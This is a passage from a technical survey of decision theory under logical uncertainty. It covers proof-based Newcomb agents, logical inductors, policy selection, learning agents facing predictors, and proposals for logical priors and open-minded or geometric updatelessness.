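*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem with an agent and an Omega that both search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds one. Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if it proves that the agent one-boxes.

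One of them uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are stronger and imply that whatever PA proves is true.

Suppose the agent uses ZFC and Omega uses PA. Omega fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent can prove that PA proves this if and only if the agent does one-box, so it finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, there is no proof of a better outcome, so the agent one-boxes and Omega fills the box.

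With the axioms swapped, the agent reasons in PA and Omega in ZFC. Suppose also that Omega searches only proofs up to some fixed length, so the agent can work out Omega's forecast by following the search to the end. The agent still can't prove in PA that a forecast based on ZFC must be right. If Omega forecasts one-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If Omega forecasts two-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent two-boxes either way, and Omega can prove this, so the box is empty.

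One commenter notes that an agent may be right to two-box if it can't even prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves "if I one-box, I get $0" and can't prove "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". The agent derives the first statement from the fact that the box is empty, which is true only because the agent two-boxes.

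### Logical inductors and the need to explore

UDT needs probabilities, which logical induction can supply, whereas proofs only settle a question or leave it open. A logical inductor works like a betting market and improves its probabilities as it runs. Trading programs buy and sell statements, each statement's price is its probability, and a separate process keeps adding statements that it has proved. The inductor sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing time can exploit them. Pₙ denotes its probabilities after n steps. With enough steps, an inductor also learns to trust proof systems stronger than its own, so the agent now has a reason to believe the forecast.

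*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent that uses a logical inductor in the obvious way can repeatedly take $5 when it could take $10. The agent runs the inductor for as long as possible, calculates the expected utility of each act given that it takes that act, and takes the best one. Suppose one trader begins with most of the market's wealth and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. These bets are conditional on the agent taking the $10, so they are void if it takes the $5. The agent believes the market's prices and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and the same thing happens in the next round.

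The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent picks an act at random in a small fraction of rounds. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 in nearly all rounds. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent learns the wrong lesson from exploration if the predictor can't foresee it. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 times its probability that the agent one-boxes into box B, and the agent departs from its habit at random in 1% of rounds.

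| The agent's habit | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes in 99% of rounds | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-boxes in 99% of rounds | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in both rows, so an agent that learns by comparing its acts will end up in the second row, where it makes about $979,000 less per round. Its data are accurate, but they show only what happens when it surprises the predictor.

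*Predictable Exploration* (2017) therefore proposes exploring in a way that the predictor can foresee. But if the agent's own inductor can also foresee the exploration, the agent already knows which act it will take, and its probabilities conditional on any other act may again be arbitrary. An opponent can also exploit an act it foresees. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if the other player foresees that the agent will cooperate in a given round, it may defect, and the agent then learns that cooperating leads to a bad outcome.

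For the second difficulty, the agent can explore whole policies instead of single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. An opponent who foresees NicerBot has a reason to cooperate, although a cunning one might defect in the hope of teaching the agent to be more generous. For the first difficulty, the agent can use an early stage of the inductor to decide when to explore and which policy to try. The exploration looks random at that stage, but anyone who runs the inductor for longer can foresee it.

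### Policy selection

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) turns this into a general procedure. Here, a policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an act. In round n, the agent does the following.

1. It runs the inductor for m = f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses these early probabilities to calculate the expected utility of every policy on a list, given that it adopts that policy.
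3. It adopts the best policy, or in rare exploration rounds a policy chosen at random.
4. It runs the inductor up to step n, feeds Pₙ to the policy, and performs the act that comes out.

In symbols, step 3 picks the policy p with the highest

E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p).

The formula uses x instead of n because an inductor run for only m steps may have no sensible beliefs about a number as large as n. The formula therefore evaluates p over whichever rounds have m as their early stage. If f is the logarithm to base 2, for example, the agent chooses its policy for round 1,048,576 after only 20 steps. The list of policies has to grow slowly with n. Otherwise most estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one the agent had overrated.

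To apply this to Agent simulates predictor, suppose the predictor has time for g(n) steps, which is more than f(n) and less than n.

| Steps | Who can run this many | What gets settled |
|---|---|---|
| f(n) | agent and predictor | the agent's policy |
| g(n) | agent and predictor | the forecast |
| n | agent only | the act |

At step f(n), the agent can't yet work out the forecast, and its probabilities still link the forecast to its policy. One-boxing looks better, so the agent adopts it as its policy. The predictor can repeat this early calculation, so it learns which policy the agent chose and fills the box. At step n, the agent knows that the box is full, but it follows the policy it already chose. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent does slightly better with a policy that one-boxes just over 95% of the time.

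The agent pays in the logical version of counterfactual mugging for the same reason, provided the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. Demski also applies the procedure to a problem called XOR blackmail. A predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if exactly one of these is true: a rare disaster will strike, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1% and the letter demands $1,000. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time and loses an average of $990, while the disaster remains just as likely. Policy selection leads the agent to refuse because the early stage takes this into account. An agent that has already received the letter may be tempted to pay, since paying would be good news about the disaster.

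In another of his cases, a creator runs the agent only after checking that its code will lead it to plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection leads the agent to plant them if its existence is still uncertain at the early stage. If the inductor starts with facts that imply the agent exists, the argument for planting no longer holds.

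### Where policy selection fails

Demski is fairly sure that policy selection doesn't solve a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying is worth 5, but a troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses in order to explore, and crossing is then worth 0. The agent should therefore cross in ordinary rounds. But suppose the early stage had a proof that crossing leads to 0. The best policy would then be to stay, so the agent would cross only to explore, and crossing really would lead to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, and from then on it crosses only when exploring. A smaller f(n) only delays when the agent finds the proof.

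Demski had not checked this proof sketch in detail, and Christiano doubted it in the comments. He suggested working out what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski expected such a trader to go broke as soon as the market accepted the proof, but agreed that somebody should check this.

The procedure also works less well for agents that search for proofs. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, such an agent would have to stop early enough for Omega to prove what the agent does, yet late enough for the agent to verify that Omega's predictions are sound. Such a stopping point is very unlikely to exist because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor probably has one, because it can come to trust the predictor without proving anything.

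Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", although he knows of no other trick that solves as many problems at once. Its success depends on f(n), which must be late enough for the agent's probabilities to be sensible but early enough that the agent doesn't yet know the things it would do better to ignore. Demski gives no principle for finding that point. Deciding how much mathematics an agent may learn before it fixes its probabilities is a difficulty for every logical prior. The agent is also stuck with a policy it chose when it knew very little, unless that policy includes a way of finding a better one.

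The trick does suggest what it means for a forecast to depend on a policy, which Dai's formula left open. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, there is a different account of what would happen if the agent acted differently for each amount of computing, and none of these accounts is uniquely correct. In Agent simulates predictor, a − b is then close to 1 after a little computing and 0 after a lot. Each value is accurate for an agent that has done that much computing, but an agent makes more money if it uses the first to choose its policy.

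### Gains in every case and gains in some cases

The agent's reason for ignoring what it has calculated is stronger in Agent simulates predictor than in counterfactual mugging. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls the first kind of problem "all-upside" and the second "mixed-upside". In an all-upside problem, the agent benefits from its commitment in the same situation in which it has to choose. As long as the predictor can foresee the policy, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, whatever prior the agent has over mathematical facts. In a mixed-upside problem, the agent gives something up for the sake of a case it no longer believes in, as when it pays $100 after hearing "tails". Whether this is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior.

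Garrabrant gives a mixed-upside problem that resembles poker. The agent knows a hidden bit (0 or 1), and the predictor gives each value a probability of 1/2. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. With a reward of $100, a policy of taking the $5 when the bit is 0 gains 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $5 = $47.50 under the prior. Garrabrant points out that someone with no secret may likewise accept a small social disadvantage to keep people guessing, so that she can hide a secret better when she has one. But an agent that updates on the bit being 0 can't get the reward, so it takes the $10. A UDT agent would go back to its prior for the bit and take the $5. A logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, so policy selection uses its early probabilities instead.

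A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* objects that somebody else gets the benefit in both all-upside and mixed-upside problems. If an agent has worked out that box B is empty, one-boxing can't fill it and can only make it the case that an agent in its position never existed. The reply is that ruling out such situations with an all-upside commitment is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. This distinction matters more under logical uncertainty, where it is unclear which prior is the real one.

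Another objection in the comments is that agents can't choose one kind of updatelessness without the other. An agent that expects a counterfactual mugging should commit to paying if it can, so it would replace any theory that told it to refuse. The post's author agrees that this is a drawback, but suspects that no theory can both be stable in this sense and handle logical uncertainty. It may then be better to have one mechanism with firm guarantees for all-upside problems and a rougher one for the rest.

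Later in the discussion, a reader works out a logical mugging in which the agent uses short proofs, the predictor uses medium ones, and only a long proof settles the coin. The agent pays, but it hasn't compared paying with refusing, because it can't establish what refusing would lead to. It is too weak to prove that no medium proof settles the coin, so for all it knows, there is a medium proof that the coin came up in its favour. From such a proof, the predictor could derive that any agent would have paid after the other result, since anything follows from a false supposition, and it would reward them all. An inductor may do better, because it can guess from experience that a particular digit is hard to calculate.

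### Learners that react to a predictor that reacts to them

The same feedback occurs if an agent learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies reinforcement learning agents in problems where the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. In one example, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car that is known for always driving cautiously, but they treat it normally if it drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, because they don't know which days those are.

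They considered value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each act and usually take the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The full box is worth 10 and the extra box 5. One-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

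p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to one-box. Yet for every value of p, the learner finds that two-boxing pays 5 more.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. Here this means that every act the policy ever selects has the highest expected reward of all available acts, given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the act it rates highest. If some other act had a higher reward under the final policy, accurate estimates would show this, and the learner would change its policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so a learner that settles down earns 5 when it could have earned 10. (In the test that Cooper and colleagues use, one-boxing can be ratifiable because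 the agent may be the predictor's simulation. A value-based learner compares acts with the forecast held fixed.)

The theorem doesn't rule out one-boxing for learners that stop exploring. If the estimates have to be accurate only for acts that the learner keeps trying, the theorem requires only that those acts are equally good. Any policy that always selects the same act meets this condition, so a learner that gives up on two-boxing early, after some bad luck, can one-box forever.

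Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to be in, and the agent survives only in the other. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always takes the act it rates highest, apart from occasional exploration, can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between cities. A learner that gradually randomises less can do better. Bell and colleagues ran thousands of simulations of such a learner in a variant where the ratifiable policy picks one city two thirds of the time. It reliably found that policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

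The result for Newcomb's problem depends heavily on the predictor. Bell and colleagues' predictor knows the probability p but not which act the agent will draw, so it never foresees when the agent will explore. They note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy. If that accuracy is 99%, an ordinary learner earns far more on average when it one-boxes than when it two-boxes, so it learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies and learn to choose the best of those they consider.

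### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a learner that doesn't compare its act with acts it didn't take. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

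- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the total reward in these tests must fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

These conditions lead to one-boxing if box B is full whenever the agent one-boxes. Consider a hypothesis that always recommends one-boxing and promises the value of the full box. The agent receives the promised reward in every test, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and from some round onwards its own estimate must be at least as high as the promise. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn that much on average, which it can't do by two-boxing against an accurate predictor. The agent can safely reject a hypothesis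 that recommends two-boxing and promises $1,001,000, because box B is empty each time the agent tests that hypothesis.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance from time to time, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, which the paper shows is generally unavoidable.

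The theory also covers uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed amount and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of pi. If nobody can predict such digits with the computing power available, the agent learns to value them at 1/2, though it needn't do so at the start. The theory specifies what the agent will eventually do over a long series of problems, and doesn't give a probability for a single bet.

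A more common standard for learners is to minimise regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best act would have earned in the same rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard and use a version of Newcomb's problem to show why. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing is worth p/4 more.

| Policy | Reward | Best act's reward under the same forecast | Regret |
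|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box (p = 1) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always two-box (p = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that minimises regret chooses the policy with the lower reward, because that policy also lowers the value of the act it doesn't take, from 1 to 0.25.

The apparent contradiction between this theory and the theorem about ratifiable policies comes mainly from a difference in the predictors. The guarantee about one-boxing holds only if the box is full even in rounds when the agent is just testing a hypothesis, so the predictor has to foresee the tests. The guarantee also seems to cover only all-upside problems, because the agent tries to get the highest reward in the present round, and paying Omega the $100 it asks for can only lower that reward.

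### Should a very weak predictor matter?

Some people doubt that Agent simulates predictor is a fair test of a decision theory. A test would be unfair if, for example, it rewarded agents for using a theory whose name comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's problem is supposed to be fair because the predictor's forecast depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* argues that this defence fails when the predictor is weak. Such a predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough for it, so two agents that make the same decision can get different amounts of money.

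One reply is to treat the problem as the latest in a long series. If the predictor is a logical inductor that has seen the agent's actions in earlier rounds, it will eventually learn any regular policy, however complicated the program that produces it. The payoff then depends only on the policy.

A critic on LessWrong accepts the reply for predictors that learn from past choices, and agrees that the agent should learn to one-box against them. If a predictor only analyses the agent's code and ignores its actions, the critic expects a learner to two-box, and doubts that this is a mistake. The critic half-jokingly imagines a "predictor" with a single line of code that makes it defect, plus a comment that it defects only because it knows the agent will. The comment doesn't affect the output, so a − b is zero and the agent should ignore the comment. A defender of the problem agrees that some predictors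 are too weak to matter. The two disagree about predictors that are weaker than the agent but can still follow part of its reasoning.

The critic and the defender also disagree about an agent that cares very little about the future. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 in this round and adds $1,000,000 in the next, so it is worth it unless the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today. The critic thinks an agent that impatient should two-box, since it is getting what it wants. This seems right if the first forecast is fixed in advance. But the defender is considering a predictor that has studied the agent's code and is likely to be right in the first round. An agent that predictably one-boxes then earns more in that round, so impatience doesn't justify two-boxing.

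The critic responds that a predictor can't be both much weaker than the agent and reliable from the start, because the agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. The defender replies that the agent could do this but would gain nothing by making itself unpredictable, and a predictor that accounts for this needn't forecast that the agent will do so.

The two come closer to agreeing once they treat a decision as something that takes time. If the agent can commit itself early in its deliberation, even a slow predictor can see the commitment. The critic then describes a learner that could discover this. In each round, the predictor tries to simulate the agent, and succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that takes too much computation for the predictor to copy. If the simulation fails, the predictor assumes the worst. The learner can find out that it gets a full box whenever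 it avoids such programs and takes one box. An agent that prefers this result will not run the predictor's program, even though it has the computing power to do so.

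## How much mathematics may the agent learn before it fixes its probabilities?

In policy selection, an agent chooses its policy early in its calculations, but the procedure doesn't specify how early. The most extreme answer is that an agent should fix its probabilities for mathematical statements at the start and never revise them. The 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency over time seems to require this.

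Suppose a programmer assigns probability 1/2 to the millionth digit of pi being even, and writes a program that will calculate the digit and then play the logical mugging for her. She wants it to pay the $100 when Omega asks. But once the program has proved that the digit is even, Omega's reason for asking is as certain to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program then lowers its probability for an odd digit to zero, it will refuse, and she will wish she had committed it to paying beforehand.

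One attraction of UDT is that the agent doesn't need to bind itself in advance, since it already does what it would have committed to. The program must therefore keep giving a weight of one half to the digit being odd, even when it has a proof that the digit is even. The post concludes that an agent that can bet on digits of pi seems to need a permanent logical prior, and calls this conclusion startling.

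The argument covers only facts that were still uncertain when the agent, or whoever wrote it, fixed the prior. So it doesn't quite follow that the agent must pay when the fact is as simple as 2 + 2 = 4. As one commenter points out, an agent would know that before it could commit to anything, so paying would never have looked like a good policy.

### Objections to a permanent prior

Another commenter thinks UDT's usual reasoning doesn't extend to mathematics. A UDT agent normally starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an observation only shows it where in the collection it is, so it can evaluate a strategy once by adding up the results at every location. Calculating a digit changes what the agent thinks the collection contains, so the same strategy has different values before and after the calculation. The commenter doesn't know how to balance the two values, but leans towards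 refusing to pay.

A third reader objects by imagining a safe that opens as soon as someone solves a certain mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the solution, which suggests treating both kinds of ignorance alike. The comparison works well until the safe opens, but after that only the contents, not the solution, could have been different without contradiction.

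The answer may also depend on what we want from a decision theory. A programmer deciding what program to write doesn't know the digit, and so has good reason to give the program a logical prior. Someone who already knows the digit and is deciding what to do now needs a further reason to use the probabilities they would have assigned before learning it. The 2012 argument gives that reason only to people who already accept that they should do whatever they would have committed to.

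*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* observes that an agent that updates can usually recover from a poor start, because reasonable priors tend to converge as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent never revises its prior, so if that prior is wrong about mathematics, the agent may follow a bad strategy forever.

A poor prior is less dangerous in straight bets, where the agent can still choose to calculate first and then bet on the result, than in problems where the payoff in one case depends on what the agent would do in another. For example, an agent that fixed its prior before learning Benford's law would treat the first digit of 2^65536 as a fair coin, and would always refuse the $10 deal, even though the law makes it worth taking.

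It is also unclear when the agent should fix its prior. The same post reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about this, and that the strongest view sets the prior from a point before the agent existed, since somebody may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. Such a prior would include nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish, and an agent that is updateless about mathematics has to set aside much of that too.

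The post's alternative is an evidential decision theorist that makes commitments using everything it currently knows, including mathematics. People on LessWrong call the resulting agent "Son of EDT". In the logical mugging, it pays if it foresaw the game and committed before calculating the digit, and refuses if it first heard of the game afterwards. The old problem returns if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. The post suggests that the problem may be less serious for mathematics, because the agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself.

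### Does the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma help?

Some people have tried to support logical updatelessness with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega always asks for $100 and rewards an agent that would also have paid after the opposite announcement. The 2020 post on the logical version argues that an agent should pay in this game because always paying leaves it better off whatever the digit is, and that it should therefore pay in the logical mugging too.

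The second step doesn't follow, because an agent can pay in this game even after fully updating. Suppose Omega announces that the digit is even, and the agent gives an odd digit no weight at all. In the real world, Omega has still forecast how the agent would have responded to "odd". If the agent thinks its responses to the two announcements are likely to match, paying is evidence of a favourable forecast. Since that forecast is worth $10,000, paying $100 is better if it raises the forecast's probability by more than 1 percentage point. An evidential decision theorist reasons the same way in Newcomb's problem.

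In the ordinary logical mugging, the same agent refuses even if D is 1, because Omega never pays the $10,000 when the digit is even. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is therefore evidence against an agent that updates and ignores the link between its two responses, but it gives an agent that recognises the link no reason to keep a permanent prior.

### Attempts to build a logical prior

An agent that wants a permanent logical prior also needs a way to construct one. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes several attempts from 2013 to find a probability distribution over mathematical theories that might contain undetected inconsistencies.

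The starting point was a method by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano that produces only consistent theories. It begins with no axioms and goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or disproves the axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise the method chooses at random whether to add the axiom or its negation. The method can't represent doubt about a digit of pi once the theory contains enough arithmetic to determine that digit.

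The workshop's first attempt therefore checked only for short proofs of a contradiction. A theory that wrongly makes a distant digit odd can pass this test, because exposing the mistake takes a long calculation. But the construction can get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation may each allow a short proof of a contradiction. Together, the two proofs show that the theory was already inconsistent, but the combined proof may be too long to count. The researchers considered adjusting the earlier probabilities when this happened, but dropped the idea because the probabilities might then oscillate forever.

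In their next attempt, they gave every theory a "quality" between 0 and 1, the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. A consistent theory satisfies them all and has quality 1. A statement has the quality of the highest-quality theory containing it. They then said that A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A, so that the most consistent way for A to be true also makes B true.

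This definition gives contradictory answers even about ordinary arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency, so adding either "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation creates no contradiction. Both resulting theories have quality 1, so Peano arithmetic counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it is inconsistent. An Omega that used this definition might likewise find both that the agent would have paid and that it would have refused.

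The third attempt, which the notes call successful, weights proofs by their length. Suppose someone generates random proofs, with shorter ones more likely, and discards the invalid ones. To find out what follows from an act, the agent looks at how often each value of u occurs among the proofs of the form "if I do this, my utility is u". For example, if every extra symbol halves a proof's probability, a proof with 20 symbols gets 1,024 times as much weight as one with 30.

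The method still works if the theory contains a hidden contradiction. An agent can form one theory by adding "the billionth digit is odd" to Peano arithmetic and another by adding "the billionth digit is even", then give each some weight. One of these theories is inconsistent and so proves every statement, but most of its proofs of absurd statements require calculating the digit, so they are long and have little influence. The method would probably do much worse if the agent added 2 + 2 = 5, which leads to a contradiction in a few lines.

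If the agent gives the two theories equal weight and can only accept or refuse a straight bet at the mugging's stakes, it accepts, although it would do better to calculate the digit first. The researchers therefore also let the agent choose a program to run next, instead of an answer, so that it can calculate the digit before betting. The resulting algorithm, "UDT1.5", calculates the digit in a straight bet and pays in the mugging.

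But UDT1.5 does this only "given a suitable prior". It covers how an agent uses a logical prior, and the notes don't give the weight each theory should get. An agent that gave the odd theory a weight of one in a thousand would refuse to pay and still be following the algorithm.

A later proposal was to get these weights from a universal inductor, a kind of logical inductor that doesn't start from any particular axioms. One part of the agent deduces logical facts. Another part uses the inductor's probabilities to choose a policy, which assigns an act to everything the first part might deduce. Since the agent chooses its policy before looking at the deductions, it seems to be updateless about mathematics.

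The proposal's author presents it as a failure. The inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, but it may not be uncertain about a digit of pi. It favours sequences that a short program can generate, and the digits of pi are one such sequence. A program for a sequence that departs from pi after 9,999 digits must also specify where the change occurs. If this takes 14 extra bits, the altered sequence gets roughly 1/16,000 of the weight of the real one. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of an odd digit is at least about 1 in 101. The agent therefore refuses to pay, even though it never updates on the digit, because the digit was already in its prior.

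### Learning calculations but not observations

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every construction must trade off commitment against learning. An agent that lets its acts depend on a digit can use the digit wherever it is relevant, including in situations it couldn't have foreseen, but it loses the benefits of acting on a plan that covers both parities.

Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and then decides which facts to use, it loses its commitment if that decision depends on what it has learned, and is simply updateless if it doesn't. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because it can react to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the past self still had to decide which acts should depend on which information, and could have decided badly.

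A commenter proposes that the agent update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent pays in Nesov's original mugging but refuses to pay in the logical one. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and the commenter accepts its refusal in logical muggings because they seem rare. If the agent expects one, it can still commit to paying before it does the calculation.

Soto replies that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information. For example, when one of the calculators discussed earlier shows "even", its display is both an observation of a device and the result of a computation. He also expects situations like the logical mugging to arise when agents bargain while trying to predict each other. The rule also fails in Agent simulates predictor, even though that problem is all-upside. An agent that updates on its calculation of the forecast takes both boxes.

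### Letting some discoveries change the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a middle position for agents that haven't thought of everything. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it uses its current understanding to work out what prior it should have had at the beginning. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that revised prior. It doesn't condition on the event that made it aware of the possibility.

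Their example is a game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves, and both crash if both dare. Alice plays against a predictor who forecasts her policy and moves first. If her policy is always to dare, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve in response to a dare, the predictor dares and she gets −1. She therefore plans to dare. The predictor dares anyway, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever her policy is. Against such a predictor, she gets −10 if she dares and −1 if she swerves.

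Let c be the probability that Alice should have given to crazy predictors at the start. A policy of daring is worth −10c and a policy of swerving −1, so she swerves if c is above 1/10. If c is 1/20, she dares, since −0.5 is better than −1. If Alice instead conditioned on the predictor's move, she would swerve for any value of c, because the predictor has already dared and daring too would cause a crash.

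An ordinary predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. If it knows that she will settle on a c above 1/10, it can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues also describe a version of Alice that returns to her old policy whenever revising it would let a predictor exploit her this way. That version keeps daring, which at c = 1/2 has an expected value of −5 under the prior she now thinks she should have had. They prefer the version that swerves, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

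They leave logical uncertainty for later work, but their rule suggests that an agent that has always considered both parities should keep its prior and pay, because calculating the digit doesn't make it aware of a new possibility. They do think an agent should plausibly be able to reconsider its prior if it discovers a better principle for setting priors. Benford's law might count as such a principle. If so, the agent would lower its probability for an even first digit from 50% to 39.1% when it learned the law, but wouldn't raise it to 100% when it did the multiplication.

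Demski's 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness goes further by letting ordinary evidence eventually change the prior. He imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. A UDT agent pays every time, because the calculation never changes. Demski expects many readers to have doubts by the hundredth week, and more doubts if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

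He also describes a "Lizard World", whose inhabitants reward agents for following an updating decision theory everywhere else. Suppose a UDT agent on Earth gave Lizard World a prior probability of λ and expected a reward of R there. It refuses to pay Omega if

λ × R > (1 − λ) × $4,950.

If λ is 1%, a reward of more than $490,050 is enough. The lizards have the same effect as No-mega did in the first counterfactual mugging, but here the agent still takes them into account in its policy even if it has had overwhelming evidence for years that it lives on Earth.

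A reader objected that updating agents have similar trouble, since one might never eat apples in case a god rewards this after death. Demski replied that an updating agent can at least lose confidence in such a god as evidence comes in, whereas a UDT agent uses only the prior probability.

Demski therefore considers a rule under which the agent applies UDT at time t with a prior that includes everything it had observed by some earlier time, which keeps advancing. If that earlier time lags a year behind, the agent keeps paying Omega for a year after learning the result of the coin toss, which costs about $5,200, and then stops. A defender of UDT would say that an agent with this rule has a reason to commit itself to keep paying. Demski answers that he knows of no proof that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that an agent unsure which prior is right has good reason to learn.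 He doesn't firmly endorse the rule.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski suggests that the agent might instead let its hypotheses bargain with one another. In a toy example, Omega visits five times because of a single coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth under heads and its final wealth under tails, instead of the average of the two.

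| Number of payments | Wealth if the coin favours the agent | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

UDT pays all five times because each payment adds $4,950 to the average. Under the bargaining rule, the agent pays twice and then stops, because another payment would take too large a share of the money left in the losing case.

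Demski (2025) turns this into a general proposal in *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and calculates the utility it would expect under each if it simply updated. Among policies that do at least as well as this fallback under every hypothesis, it picks the one with the highest product of gains over the fallback, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

The proposal is for a machine that has to learn what humans value. In Demski's example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the machine will find out which within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The table gives the prior expected value of each policy, first when the values under each hypothesis are applied only to the world where that hypothesis is true, and then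 when they are applied to both worlds with equal weight.

| Policy | Counts its own world | Counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, UDT always makes rainbows, even after it has learned that humans value puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the machine makes what humans value, because this is the fallback and any change that adds rainbows takes away puppies. One reader thought that always making rainbows was correct here, since under either hypothesis it doesn't matter which world the rainbows or puppies are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the 50% describes how much people care about each, but not if it describes their uncertainty about what they value, because then making only rainbows could leave them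 with nothing they value.

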